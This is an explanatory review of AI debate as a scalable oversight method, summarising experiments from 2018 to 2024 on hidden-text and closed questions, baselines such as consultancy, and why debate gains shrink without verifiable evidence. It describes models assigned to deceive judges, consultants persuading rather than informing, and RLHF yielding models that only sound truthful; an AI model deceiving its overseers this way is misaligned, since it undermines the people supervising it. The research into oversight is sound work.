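# AI debate on closed questions when the judge has no evidence to consult

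## What these experiments measure, and against what

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question. A less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the idea while working at the AI company OpenAI. Researchers have since tested it mainly on questions whose answers they already hold, by counting how often the judge gets them right. (Another technique, in which several models discuss a question until they agree, also goes by the name of debate. It has no judge and is a different thing.)

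Judges have gained most from debate on hidden-text questions, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and software confirms that their quotations are genuine. Gains have been smaller, and sometimes absent, on closed questions, which have a definite answer but come with no source text for anyone to consult. Examples include sums and questions about the melting point of a metal. The apparent size of this difference depends partly on what a study compares debate with, and studies have used different comparisons.

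### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is. This problem grows as models take on questions that their supervisors could not answer themselves. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight.

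A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can recognise success in others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues wanted to address a harder class of tasks, in which an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Debate rewards a second, equally capable model for finding that flaw and pointing it out, because one debater's win is the other's loss. The scheme depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical matter.

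In the full proposal, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward during training. The models learn what wins over many debates, and can afterwards answer questions without debating. Most experiments instead prompt existing models or hire people to debate, and use the judge's accuracy as a rough sign of how good a training signal debate would provide.

### From question to score

A typical experiment starts from a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The researchers keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, so a judge who guesses will score 50%. The choice of wrong answer matters, and it differs between papers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the wrong option that human readers had rated the most tempting, while *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024)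 picked one at random.

Each debater then receives a side to defend. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and neither prompt indicated which side was true. The debaters wrote their opening arguments at the same time, read each other's, and wrote again, for three rounds in total. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of choices, over the whole set of questions, that match the answer key. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, and some favour whichever answer comes first, so the team limited each argument to 150 words and gave its model judges every transcript twice, with the order of the debaters reversed.

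People can fill any of these roles. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and let the human judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges gave a probability for each answer rather than just choosing one. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before the deduction, a judge who put 80% on the correct answer scored about −0.32, and one who put 20% on it scored about −2.32. This rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. The deduction discourages long debates because, with unlimited rounds, debaters could eventually quote the whole story and the judge would no longer need their arguments.

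Assigning the sides departs from the original proposal, in which both debaters choose what to defend and may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage that neither debater has to lie. For experiments, though, they also recommended assigning one player to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy. Kenton and colleagues later let models defend the answer they would have given themselves. Developers have trained most current models to be honest, so a model assigned the wrong answer may concede. Khan and colleagues point out that if debaters always conceded when they were wrong, the judge would be 100% accurate but the method would be useless, because neither debater would concede when there is no answer key and the model cannot determine the right answer.

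### How a dispute is supposed to narrow

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) argues that a weak judge can referee strong debaters because the judge need only assess the last point in dispute, not follow the whole case. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. Each attacks the other's weakest point rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, and the exchange ends on a statement the judge can assess. The complete case for an answer is a branching tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show anyone, but a debate between strong players follows a single path through it.

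Counting primes shows precisely how the mechanism works. Suppose Alice claims to know π(x), the number of primes up to x, for some very large x, and Bob thinks her total is wrong. Alice must also state π(x/2), which splits her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half, Bob again names a wrong count, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge checks whether that number is prime. For x around a billion, this takes about thirty splits, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. If Alice's original total is correct, Bob has no way to win.

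Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its work grows only moderately with the size of the question, can solve problems in the class P by itself. If one adviser supplies an answer with a proof to check, the judge can solve problems in NP. With optimal debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can solve problems in PSPACE, which need only a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Formally, the first player wins under optimal play if there is an opening x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is an answer x₂, and so on, ending in a verdict H from the judge in the first player's favour.

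The theorem assumes perfect play, which can require a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original framework had the honest debater simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially many, and extended the result to systems that behave randomly.

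A different worry is whether human judges can reliably assess an inference whose terms they don't know. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met. The debaters might narrow it to the inference that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues conceded that this should leave readers uneasy, and that experiments would have to test how reliably people judge such steps. The example also depends on the debaters agreeing about the premises. If one of them denied that left adjoints are unique, the judge would need a proof or a textbook to settle the matter.

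### Steps a judge can check, and facts it cannot

Khan and colleagues also warn that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. On hidden-text questions, verified quotes show the judge parts of the text. Without them, according to the paper, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Closed questions have no verified quotes, so how far a debate can narrow the disagreement depends on the information in the question itself.

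Some closed questions are self-contained, meaning that they state everything needed to check the answer. For example, a tank contains 240 litres of water, a pump removes 15 litres a minute for 12 minutes, and someone then pours in 30 litres. How much is in the tank? One debater says 90 litres, and the other says 110 because they multiplied 15 by 12 and got 160. Once the first debater points to that step, the judge can check that the product is 180 and settle the dispute. Even a judge who would have made the same mistake alone can recognise it. Logic puzzles and many questions about short pieces of code are also self-contained.

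Other closed questions require the debaters to recall facts that the question does not state. Suppose the question is whether tungsten or rhenium melts at the higher temperature. The honest debater says that tungsten melts at 3,422 °C and rhenium at 3,186 °C, and the opponent swaps the figures. The judge can check that each debater's conclusion follows from the figures given. The debaters disagree only about which figure belongs to which metal, and further rounds will not make that easier to check. The debate has narrowed to a point that is as hard for the judge to settle as the original question.

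Debate could still help with recall indirectly, by prompting the judge to remember relevant evidence. For example, the honest debater might mention that manufacturers made light-bulb filaments from tungsten because it withstands great heat, and the judge might already know that. A judge who remembers nothing relevant can only compare the debaters' confident claims.

Many questions mix the two kinds. A hard physics problem may require both a remembered constant and a long derivation, and a judge could check only the derivation from the page. The tasks that Kenton and colleagues call closed include grade-school arithmetic, artificial logic puzzles and college-level exam questions on many subjects, so an average over all of them combines cases for which the theory predicts quite different results.

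### What separates the debaters from the judge

Researchers cannot score a judge on questions that nobody can answer, so they use a substitute test called sandwiching. As Julian Michael describes it in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they give a non-expert a method for supervising an AI, such as debate, and see whether the result reaches expert level. This requires giving the debaters some advantage over the judge. An appendix by Khan and colleagues distinguishes three ways to do this.

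With an information gap, the debaters have a source that the judge lacks. All three may be copies of the same model, but only the debaters have read the story. Irving and colleagues suggested this substitute for a gap in ability in 2018, when few AI systems outperformed people at anything suitable for debate. They described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

With a capability gap, the debaters and the judge see the same material, but the debaters are stronger models. The appendix gives the example of GPT-4-Turbo debating before GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model from the same company. A capability gap is closer to the situation that motivates the research. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding an article limits the judge artificially, whereas future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge together. But a capability gap is hard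 to study, because a judge weak enough to need help with a question may also be too weak to understand the help. An information gap avoids this problem, since the experimenter can use the best available model as judge and withhold the text.

In the third arrangement, the debaters and the judge are the same model with the same material, so there is no gap between them. The experiment tests whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself, which provides little evidence about supervising a model more capable than the judge.

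The gap also changes how the judge can use the transcript. A judge who has not read the story has only the transcript to rely on, and Michael and colleagues found that their judges started within five percentage points of even odds in 91% of debates. On a closed question, the judge already has its own beliefs and may ignore the debaters entirely.

### Three baselines

A judge accuracy of 72% means little without a baseline to compare it with. The debate advantage is the judge's accuracy with debate minus the accuracy under the baseline, so its value depends on which baseline is used.

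In the simplest baseline, the judge answers alone, seeing only the question and the two candidate answers. Papers call this "naive", "direct QA" or "QA without article". For this baseline on closed questions, Khan and colleagues recommend letting the judge see worked examples or reason step by step before it answers, while Kenton and colleagues simply asked for an answer. A judge that can reason first may set a higher baseline.

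For hidden-text questions there is also answering with the text, in which the judge reads the whole source for itself. This usually marks the ceiling, and it allows researchers to express a result as the share of the distance covered:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone)

If a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the text and 70% with debate, debate has made up half the difference. Closed questions have no text, so there is no upper limit of this kind to compare debate against.

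The remaining baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. To keep the amount of reading equal, the consultant gets twice the space per round that each debater would have. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know which. Accuracy is therefore the average of two quite different situations:

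consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

A hypothetical judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when the consultant defends it and 40% of the time when the consultant defends the wrong one. Consultancy accuracy is the average of the two, 65%. The same judge scores 70% alone and 72% after a debate, so the debate advantage is 7 percentage points over consultancy and 2 over answering alone. A paper could correctly report either figure in its abstract.

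The invented judge would have been more accurate without a consultant. An honest consultant raised its accuracy by 20 points and a dishonest one lowered it by 30, for an average loss of 5. Debate's 7-point lead over consultancy therefore consists of 5 points of avoided harm and a 2-point gain over the judge alone. This distinction seldom matters on hidden-text questions, because the judge alone is close to 50% and a consultancy score of 65% would be a real improvement. On closed questions the judge often starts much higher, and a method can beat consultancy comfortably while adding almost nothing to the judge's own accuracy. A small gain over the judge alone is also harder to establish. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions for each task, which gives a standard error of about four points at an accuracy near 70%, so a two-point gain on a single task could easily be due to chance.

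Khan and colleagues compare debate with consultancy for the information gap, and with the judge's unaided performance for the other two arrangements. Each baseline is sensible in its own setting, but a gain over consultancy on stories and a gain over answering alone on arithmetic are different quantities. Subtracting the arithmetic gain from the story gain therefore does not show how much the hidden text mattered.

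### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong on half the questions. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person evaluates one model that may have learned to persuade instead of inform. Assigning the wrong answer deliberately produces behaviour that training might otherwise produce by accident. A debate contains one true and one false case, so the format gives the judge no hint about which is right. Splitting the consultant's assignments evenly does the same for consultancy, which puts the two methods on an equal footing.

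One of the researchers behind these experiments defended the even split more fully in an online discussion. If the consultant were a model known to be right 90% of the time, the judge could score 90% by accepting whatever it said, without supervising it at all. With an even split, that strategy scores only 50%, and anything above that must come from the content of the exchange or from what the judge already knew. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add in *Confirmation Bias* that the split gives an experiment equal statistical power for the cases in which the model is right and those in which it is wrong. They also note that it leaves out a danger of ordinary use, where people know that a model is usually correct and may therefore accept its errors without scrutiny.

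Critics say consultancy is too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably a weak baseline in their own experiments, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They say a significant lead over the judge answering alone would be strong evidence for debate. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that researchers should instead train the consultant to pick whichever side it can defend most convincingly, and take its pick as the answer. If truth is slightly easier to defend on average but the judge's reactions are very noisy, the noise would decide most debates and leave the judge's accuracy near 50%. A consultant that had learned which side is easier to defend on average would choose the true side every time.

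That argument holds only if the true side is more convincing when the judge hears just one side, and a commenter on the post doubted that it is. A capable model can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who reads only one may accept it. The non-expert can spot the false argument only by comparing the two. The defender of the even split replied that a model trained by debate would also learn to choose its side, so a consultant that can choose its side should be compared with a debater that can do the same. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy is useful as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

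In consultancy, unlike debate, the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) separates the effects of these two differences with a double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer from consultants who never see each other's arguments. On hidden-text questions, this closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's lead over the usual baseline therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and rather little came from the rebuttals on which the 2018 argument depends.

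## 2018 to early 2024: debates about a text the judge cannot read

### Six true pixels

Language models in 2018 could not converse well enough to debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment without words. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small images, but the judge did not. Each debater named a digit, and then they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them.

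The judge was a small neural network that the team trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge network to evaluate them, so the results approximate skilled play on both sides.

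This comparison favours debate because the judge of a debate chooses between two digits, while a judge looking at random pixels chooses among ten. It also handicaps debate, because the team let the liar try all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the image as lost if any of those lies worked. In a harder version, the liar named no digit in advance, so it could switch to a different digit as the pixels appeared, and it won whenever the judge's first choice out of ten was wrong. The honest debater then won on only 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

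Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels containing ink. To disprove an 8, an honest debater would want to show a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow it.

The team also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk freely and draw rectangles, but each could reveal only one pixel. The team played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. Suppose Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot is not green, Bob can reveal a pixel there and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can infer that it is green. In principle, the option to reveal a single pixel can make a whole conversation more trustworthy, even if nobody uses it.

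### Ninety seconds with the story

Four years later, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether written arguments helped people answer questions about a story. It used QuALITY, a test that all the later experiments in this section also use. Most of its texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, with multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer by skimming. Hired writers read each story and wrote a short argument for the correct answer or for a tempting wrong one, supporting each argument with one to three snippets copied from the story.

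The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took judges to its place in the story. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled most hurried readers and had seemed the most tempting to careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments, so adding arguments to the snippets did not improve accuracy.

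In a survey of 91 of the workers, those who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who said they did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. The researchers suspected that the arguments were weak because each writer had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's case.

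Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and snippets, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The remainder includes questions judges declined to answer. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to favour abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no difference.

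Both studies found disappointing results for debate, but their baseline was unusually demanding. Judges who saw no arguments could still search the story and had passages that the two sides had picked out. The studies therefore measured what arguments add to evidence, not whether debate helps a judge who would otherwise have no evidence.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their human debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were verbatim. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). The team estimated, from the debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were correct, that even a perfect judge could score only about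 92.5%.

Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, although debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). The team's analysis of the errors helps explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld the decisive evidence and the judge had failed to extract it. A debater cannot hide a passage this way, because the opponent has read the same story and wants the judge to see that passage. When judges got debates wrong, the most common problem, in 46% of cases, was that the honest debater had missed useful evidence.

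Debate showed no such advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Human judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, a difference well within what chance could produce. The researchers attributed this partly to GPT-4's poor use of the story. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, so debate had little deception to counter. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the correct one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

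The human result also needs some caution. The study had only 19 participants, six of them members of the research team, and they served as both debaters and judges. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but devised consultancy only in June, so the two conditions involved somewhat different people at different times. The significance test also treats every debate as independent, although some shared a story or even a question. The researchers ran further checks to allow for these problems, but with a p-value of 0.04, even a small remaining bias could determine whether the result is significant.

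Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones: their judges could not see the story, could ask questions, and could continue the debate until they were satisfied. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* repeats this explanation. Later evidence supports the first reason more than the other two. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. The baseline had also changed. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and did not test the condition that had done best in 2022, in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

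Debate between AI models soon produced a gain too, even without rebuttals. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's, and software checked its quotations against the story. Before any further training, the judge was right on 73.1% of questions, compared with 67.2% when it answered alone. A score of 67.2% without the story is well above chance, so the questions and answers themselves must have contained clues, or else the model had some memory of the texts. (Training both judge and debaters raised accuracy further.)

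### Twenty-eight points

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues reported much larger gains from AI debates. They used only QuALITY questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds had answered correctly. The stories date mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to have read them. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo debated in the three-round format described earlier. For each turn, a debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, without access to the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge.

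The debaters put their quotations between special tags. The software removed punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then looked for an exact match. It marked the quotation as verified if it found one and as unverified if it didn't, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Because the software checked only that the words appeared in the story, a debater could still quote a misleading passage, leave out the next sentence, or misrepresent what a character meant.

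| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over answering alone for both kinds of judge. For the model judge, that was about 60% of the gap between answering alone and reading the story. The model's score of 48% alone suggests that it had not memorized the stories in training, which was possible because they had long been freely available online. The researchers did not test people with the full text. Readers in the original QuALITY project had scored 89% on hard questions, and the researchers expected people to do at least that well on their stricter selection.

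Debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points for the model judge and 10 for people. Much of the model's larger gain comes from its weak consultancy baseline. Julian Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which kept its accuracy close to 50%. People were more sceptical and scored 78% with a consultant, which is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

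The human results come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001). It also beat consultancy in every preliminary trial that compared the two, with various prompts and argument lengths. The 60% figure for people answering alone is less reliable. The team measured it afterwards on a separate set of 24 questions, because people who had read a debate about a story could no longer judge it without that knowledge. Some of the 28-point gap could therefore exist because one set was harder than the other.

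The team also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made by applying different amounts of selection and revision to the arguments of four models. The paper's other main finding was that debaters with higher win rates also led the judge to the truth more often when they debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. The better debaters used more verified quotes, while weaker ones invented more of theirs. The researchers thought this was probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's success. If so, debaters were persuasive partly because they could find genuine evidence.

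### Quotes without arguments

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the team tested the role of evidence directly. They ran debates and consultancies in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. In one, the debaters could write arguments but had no quote tool. In another, they could present only quotes. The third was the ordinary format, which allowed both.

Removing the quotes made the judge less accurate. The researchers thought this was because the side defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Removing the arguments made the judge much more accurate than it was with both quotes and arguments. The researchers concluded that any free text helped the wrong side persuade the judge. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because that format is more natural for people to read and closer to how they use language models.

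A question from Parrish and colleagues' second study shows how commentary can help the wrong side. It asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The quotation is genuine and doesn't mention bounty hunters, but the writer argued that demanding unharmed captives is typical of bounty hunters, which made evidence for the correct answer look like evidence for the wrong one.

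The same pattern had appeared in 2022, when human judges did best with snippets alone and slightly worse when they also had arguments, though the difference was small and those judges could also see the story. The pixel experiment was in effect a debate using only quotes, because after naming their digits the debaters could only reveal true pixels. The cat-and-dog game had suggested that debaters could safely speak freely as long as somebody could check what they said. But a sentence from a story rarely contradicts an interpretation as plainly as a pixel can contradict a claim about colour, and a debater cannot use a quotation to show that bounty hunters never appear in the story.

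The human judges' mistakes also point to the importance of evidence. The team examined all 161 wrong verdicts, which made up 12% of judgements on debates and 22% of those on consultancies, and noted every cause that contributed to each. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer used evidence poorly. Often the debater did not quote a passage in the story that would have settled the question, or used a turn to repeat an old quotation. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Failure to answer the opponent's points also contributed to 26%. In consultancy, 74% of mistakes involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

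Sixteen of the 21 human judges completed a survey during the preliminary trials, and 13 of them (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes to decide. This is weak evidence by itself because few judges responded and they were describing their own habits, but it agrees with the error analysis. The experiment that removed quotes or arguments had no human judges. The model judge sometimes believed unverified quotes despite its instructions, and a person might be harder to mislead with unsupported claims.

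These results suggest that judges did better on hidden-text questions mostly because they were shown selected pieces of the text, and that the opposing debaters helped mainly by choosing those pieces. Each debater had read the whole story and had a reason to find the passages the other would rather leave out, which would explain why Michael and colleagues' debates did better than consultancies while revealing less of the text. This kind of debate can still lead a judge to the truth, and it would be useful wherever an AI system has read far more than its supervisor. But the results give little support to the idea that the exchange of arguments itself helps a judge, which a debate without a source would have to rely on.

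### Removing the quotes but not the story

The debaters in the version without quotes had still read a story that the judge had not, so that version is not a good preview of debates on closed questions. The two are similar in that the judge sees arguments and no verified evidence. But removing the quotes only took away the judge's means of checking claims about the text, and the information gap remained.

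A judge cannot check an event in an unseen story by reasoning alone. On closed questions where the judge can check the steps or remembers something relevant, arguments could help more than they did in this experiment.

They could also be worth less. A debater who has read the story knows which answer it supports and can describe real events, even without proving them. On a hard closed question, both debaters may be unsure of the answer, and a model defending the correct side may not know why it is correct. A judge that starts well above 48% also has less to gain and can be talked out of a right answer. The experiment did not vary any of these conditions.

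Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions, expecting useful debates to depend on some form of verifiable evidence, perhaps simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also warned that stronger models may have "parametric knowledge", which is absorbed in training and which no tool can easily cite or verify. Debaters on a closed question have to draw on such knowledge, and the team's own trials without a text had already gone badly.

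## Early 2024: the first debates with nothing to quote

### Ten benchmarks, one exception

Before turning to science-fiction stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate on closed questions, hoping that a model could improve its own answers by arguing with itself. In these trials, described in an appendix, GPT-4 argued for two possible answers, and another copy of GPT-4 read the arguments and chose between them. All the copies had the same information.

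The team used ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. For comparison, GPT-4 also answered without a debate in four ways: immediately, after seeing five examples, after reasoning step by step, and after writing a plan. Debate scored below the best of these four methods on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions.

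Taking the best of four scores slightly favours the baseline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The comparison is still a reasonable test of a method for improving a model's answers, since anyone who can run a debate can also ask the model to reason step by step. Khan and colleagues did not explain why TruthfulQA was the exception. An argument for the correct answer may have reminded the judge of something it knew but would not otherwise have used, or the one win in ten could be chance.

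GPT-4 scored above 70% on all these benchmarks when it answered immediately, so debate had few mistakes to correct. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, later wrote in an online discussion that the transcript seemed to add noise to the judge's decisions, which mostly did harm when the judge was already accurate. Suppose a judge answers 85 of 100 questions correctly by itself. If debate corrects a third of its 15 mistakes but also changes 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the judge gains five correct answers and loses about five. At the same rates, a judge that started with 50 correct answers would gain about 17 and lose 3.

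The team therefore looked for questions that were harder for GPT-4 and tried GPQA, a set that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be hard to find online. GPT-4 got fewer than 40% right, even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. But the debaters were also GPT-4, and they lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case for either answer. Khan and colleagues called this observation anecdotal and gave no accuracy figure.

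Debate is hard to make useful when one model plays both the debaters and the judge. If the model knows the answer, the judge doesn't need a debate, and if it doesn't, the debaters have little information that would help the judge.

### A weaker judge

In another trial, GPT-4 debated MMLU questions with Claude 2 as the judge. The debaters were more capable than the judge but had no text hidden from it. Claude 2 was no more accurate with their arguments than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues concluded that debate was ineffective across a capability gap for models up to Claude 2, at least without training the debaters.

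They gave no figures for this trial, so there may have been a small gain or loss. The two models may also have been too similar. A reader of the paper's online announcement suggested that GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge a debate usefully, while Claude and GPT-4 were too close to the debaters in ability for debate to have much effect. Valentine agreed that a judge needed to be about as capable as GPT-4, and said the team had tried weaker judges without success. In early 2024, that left hardly any models that were capable enough to judge but clearly weaker than the best debaters.

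### Why the arguments might not have helped

The researchers suggested several reasons for these failures but did not test them separately. The reasons have different implications for later experiments, and they do not all change the judge's measured accuracy in the same direction.

The judge may have ignored the debate and answered from its own knowledge, as Khan and colleagues pointed out. Its accuracy would then be about the same with debate as without, however good or bad the arguments were, so the comparison could hide harm as well as benefit. This would fit the MMLU result with Claude 2. It could also explain some of GPT-4's losses if GPT-4 judged the debates without reasoning step by step, because the baseline included answers it had reasoned through that way.

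A judge may also read the arguments carefully but be unable to tell which is better. Khan and colleagues thought this was the main obstacle for Claude 2, and said that trivial features of one side's argument misled weaker judges more easily. If a judge decides on such features, its accuracy will move towards 50%, so debate will hurt a judge that scored well above that without it. Measured accuracy would then understate how much the same arguments could help a better judge.

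The story experiments support this explanation. Valentine said that debate greatly improved GPT-4-Turbo's judgements about hidden texts, helped Claude 2.1 only slightly, and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds. Weak judges therefore gained little even when they had verified quotes. The MMLU trial changed both the judge and the kind of question, so its failure cannot be attributed to the missing text alone.

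On GPQA, the problem seemed to be that the debaters didn't know the subject. A debater that doesn't know why its answer is correct can offer only general claims, and its opponent can do the same. A judge that relies on these arguments will move towards 50% accuracy, while one that disregards them will do no better than it did alone. Either way, the experiment will underestimate how much debate could help if the debaters knew the subject. Better debaters might solve this problem, but a better judge would not. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the MMLU trial, where GPT-4 was the more capable model.

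### Debaters that give up

Concessions, by contrast, inflate the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when the prompt told them not to. Because debaters defending the wrong answer conceded far more often, a judge could often find the correct answer just by noticing who had conceded.

For example, suppose a judge is right in 70% of debates where neither side concedes, but the debater on the wrong side concedes in one debate out of five. If the judge is right every time that happens, its overall accuracy will be 76%. The extra six points come from the debater's honest concessions, not from the judge's ability to compare arguments, and a model trying to mislead the judge would not concede.

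Khan and colleagues expected the problem to be worse on closed questions than on stories. A long story usually contains passages that seem to support a tempting wrong answer, so a debater can defend it without saying anything obviously false. Defending a wrong answer to a mathematics question requires a false proof. Models often had trouble writing a convincing one, or included a subtle error and then admitted it. Even when the debater doesn't concede, a weakly argued case makes the judge's task easier.

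The team tried to prevent concessions on closed questions by rewriting the prompts, but failed. Even small changes to the wording could increase concessions. In the story experiments, rephrasing part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of all questions. When the team gave the debater on the wrong side advice on how to deceive, the judge became more accurate, usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken this for a better way to run debates.

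For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommended choosing prompts by how often a debater wins when it argues both sides of each question. A debater that concedes loses whenever it has the wrong side, so its win rate falls even as the judge's accuracy rises. The researchers also wanted to use models trained to be helpful without being trained to avoid falsehoods, but the companies that made the leading models did not offer any. They could not substitute the version of GPT-4 without this kind of training because it had great difficulty following the debate instructions.

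Concessions raise accuracy, so they cannot explain why debate failed to beat its baselines. If they were common in the closed-question trials, debates in which neither side conceded might have done even worse. Concessions are a greater problem for positive results, because a modest gain on mathematics or exam questions could come entirely from them.

### Grade-school mathematics

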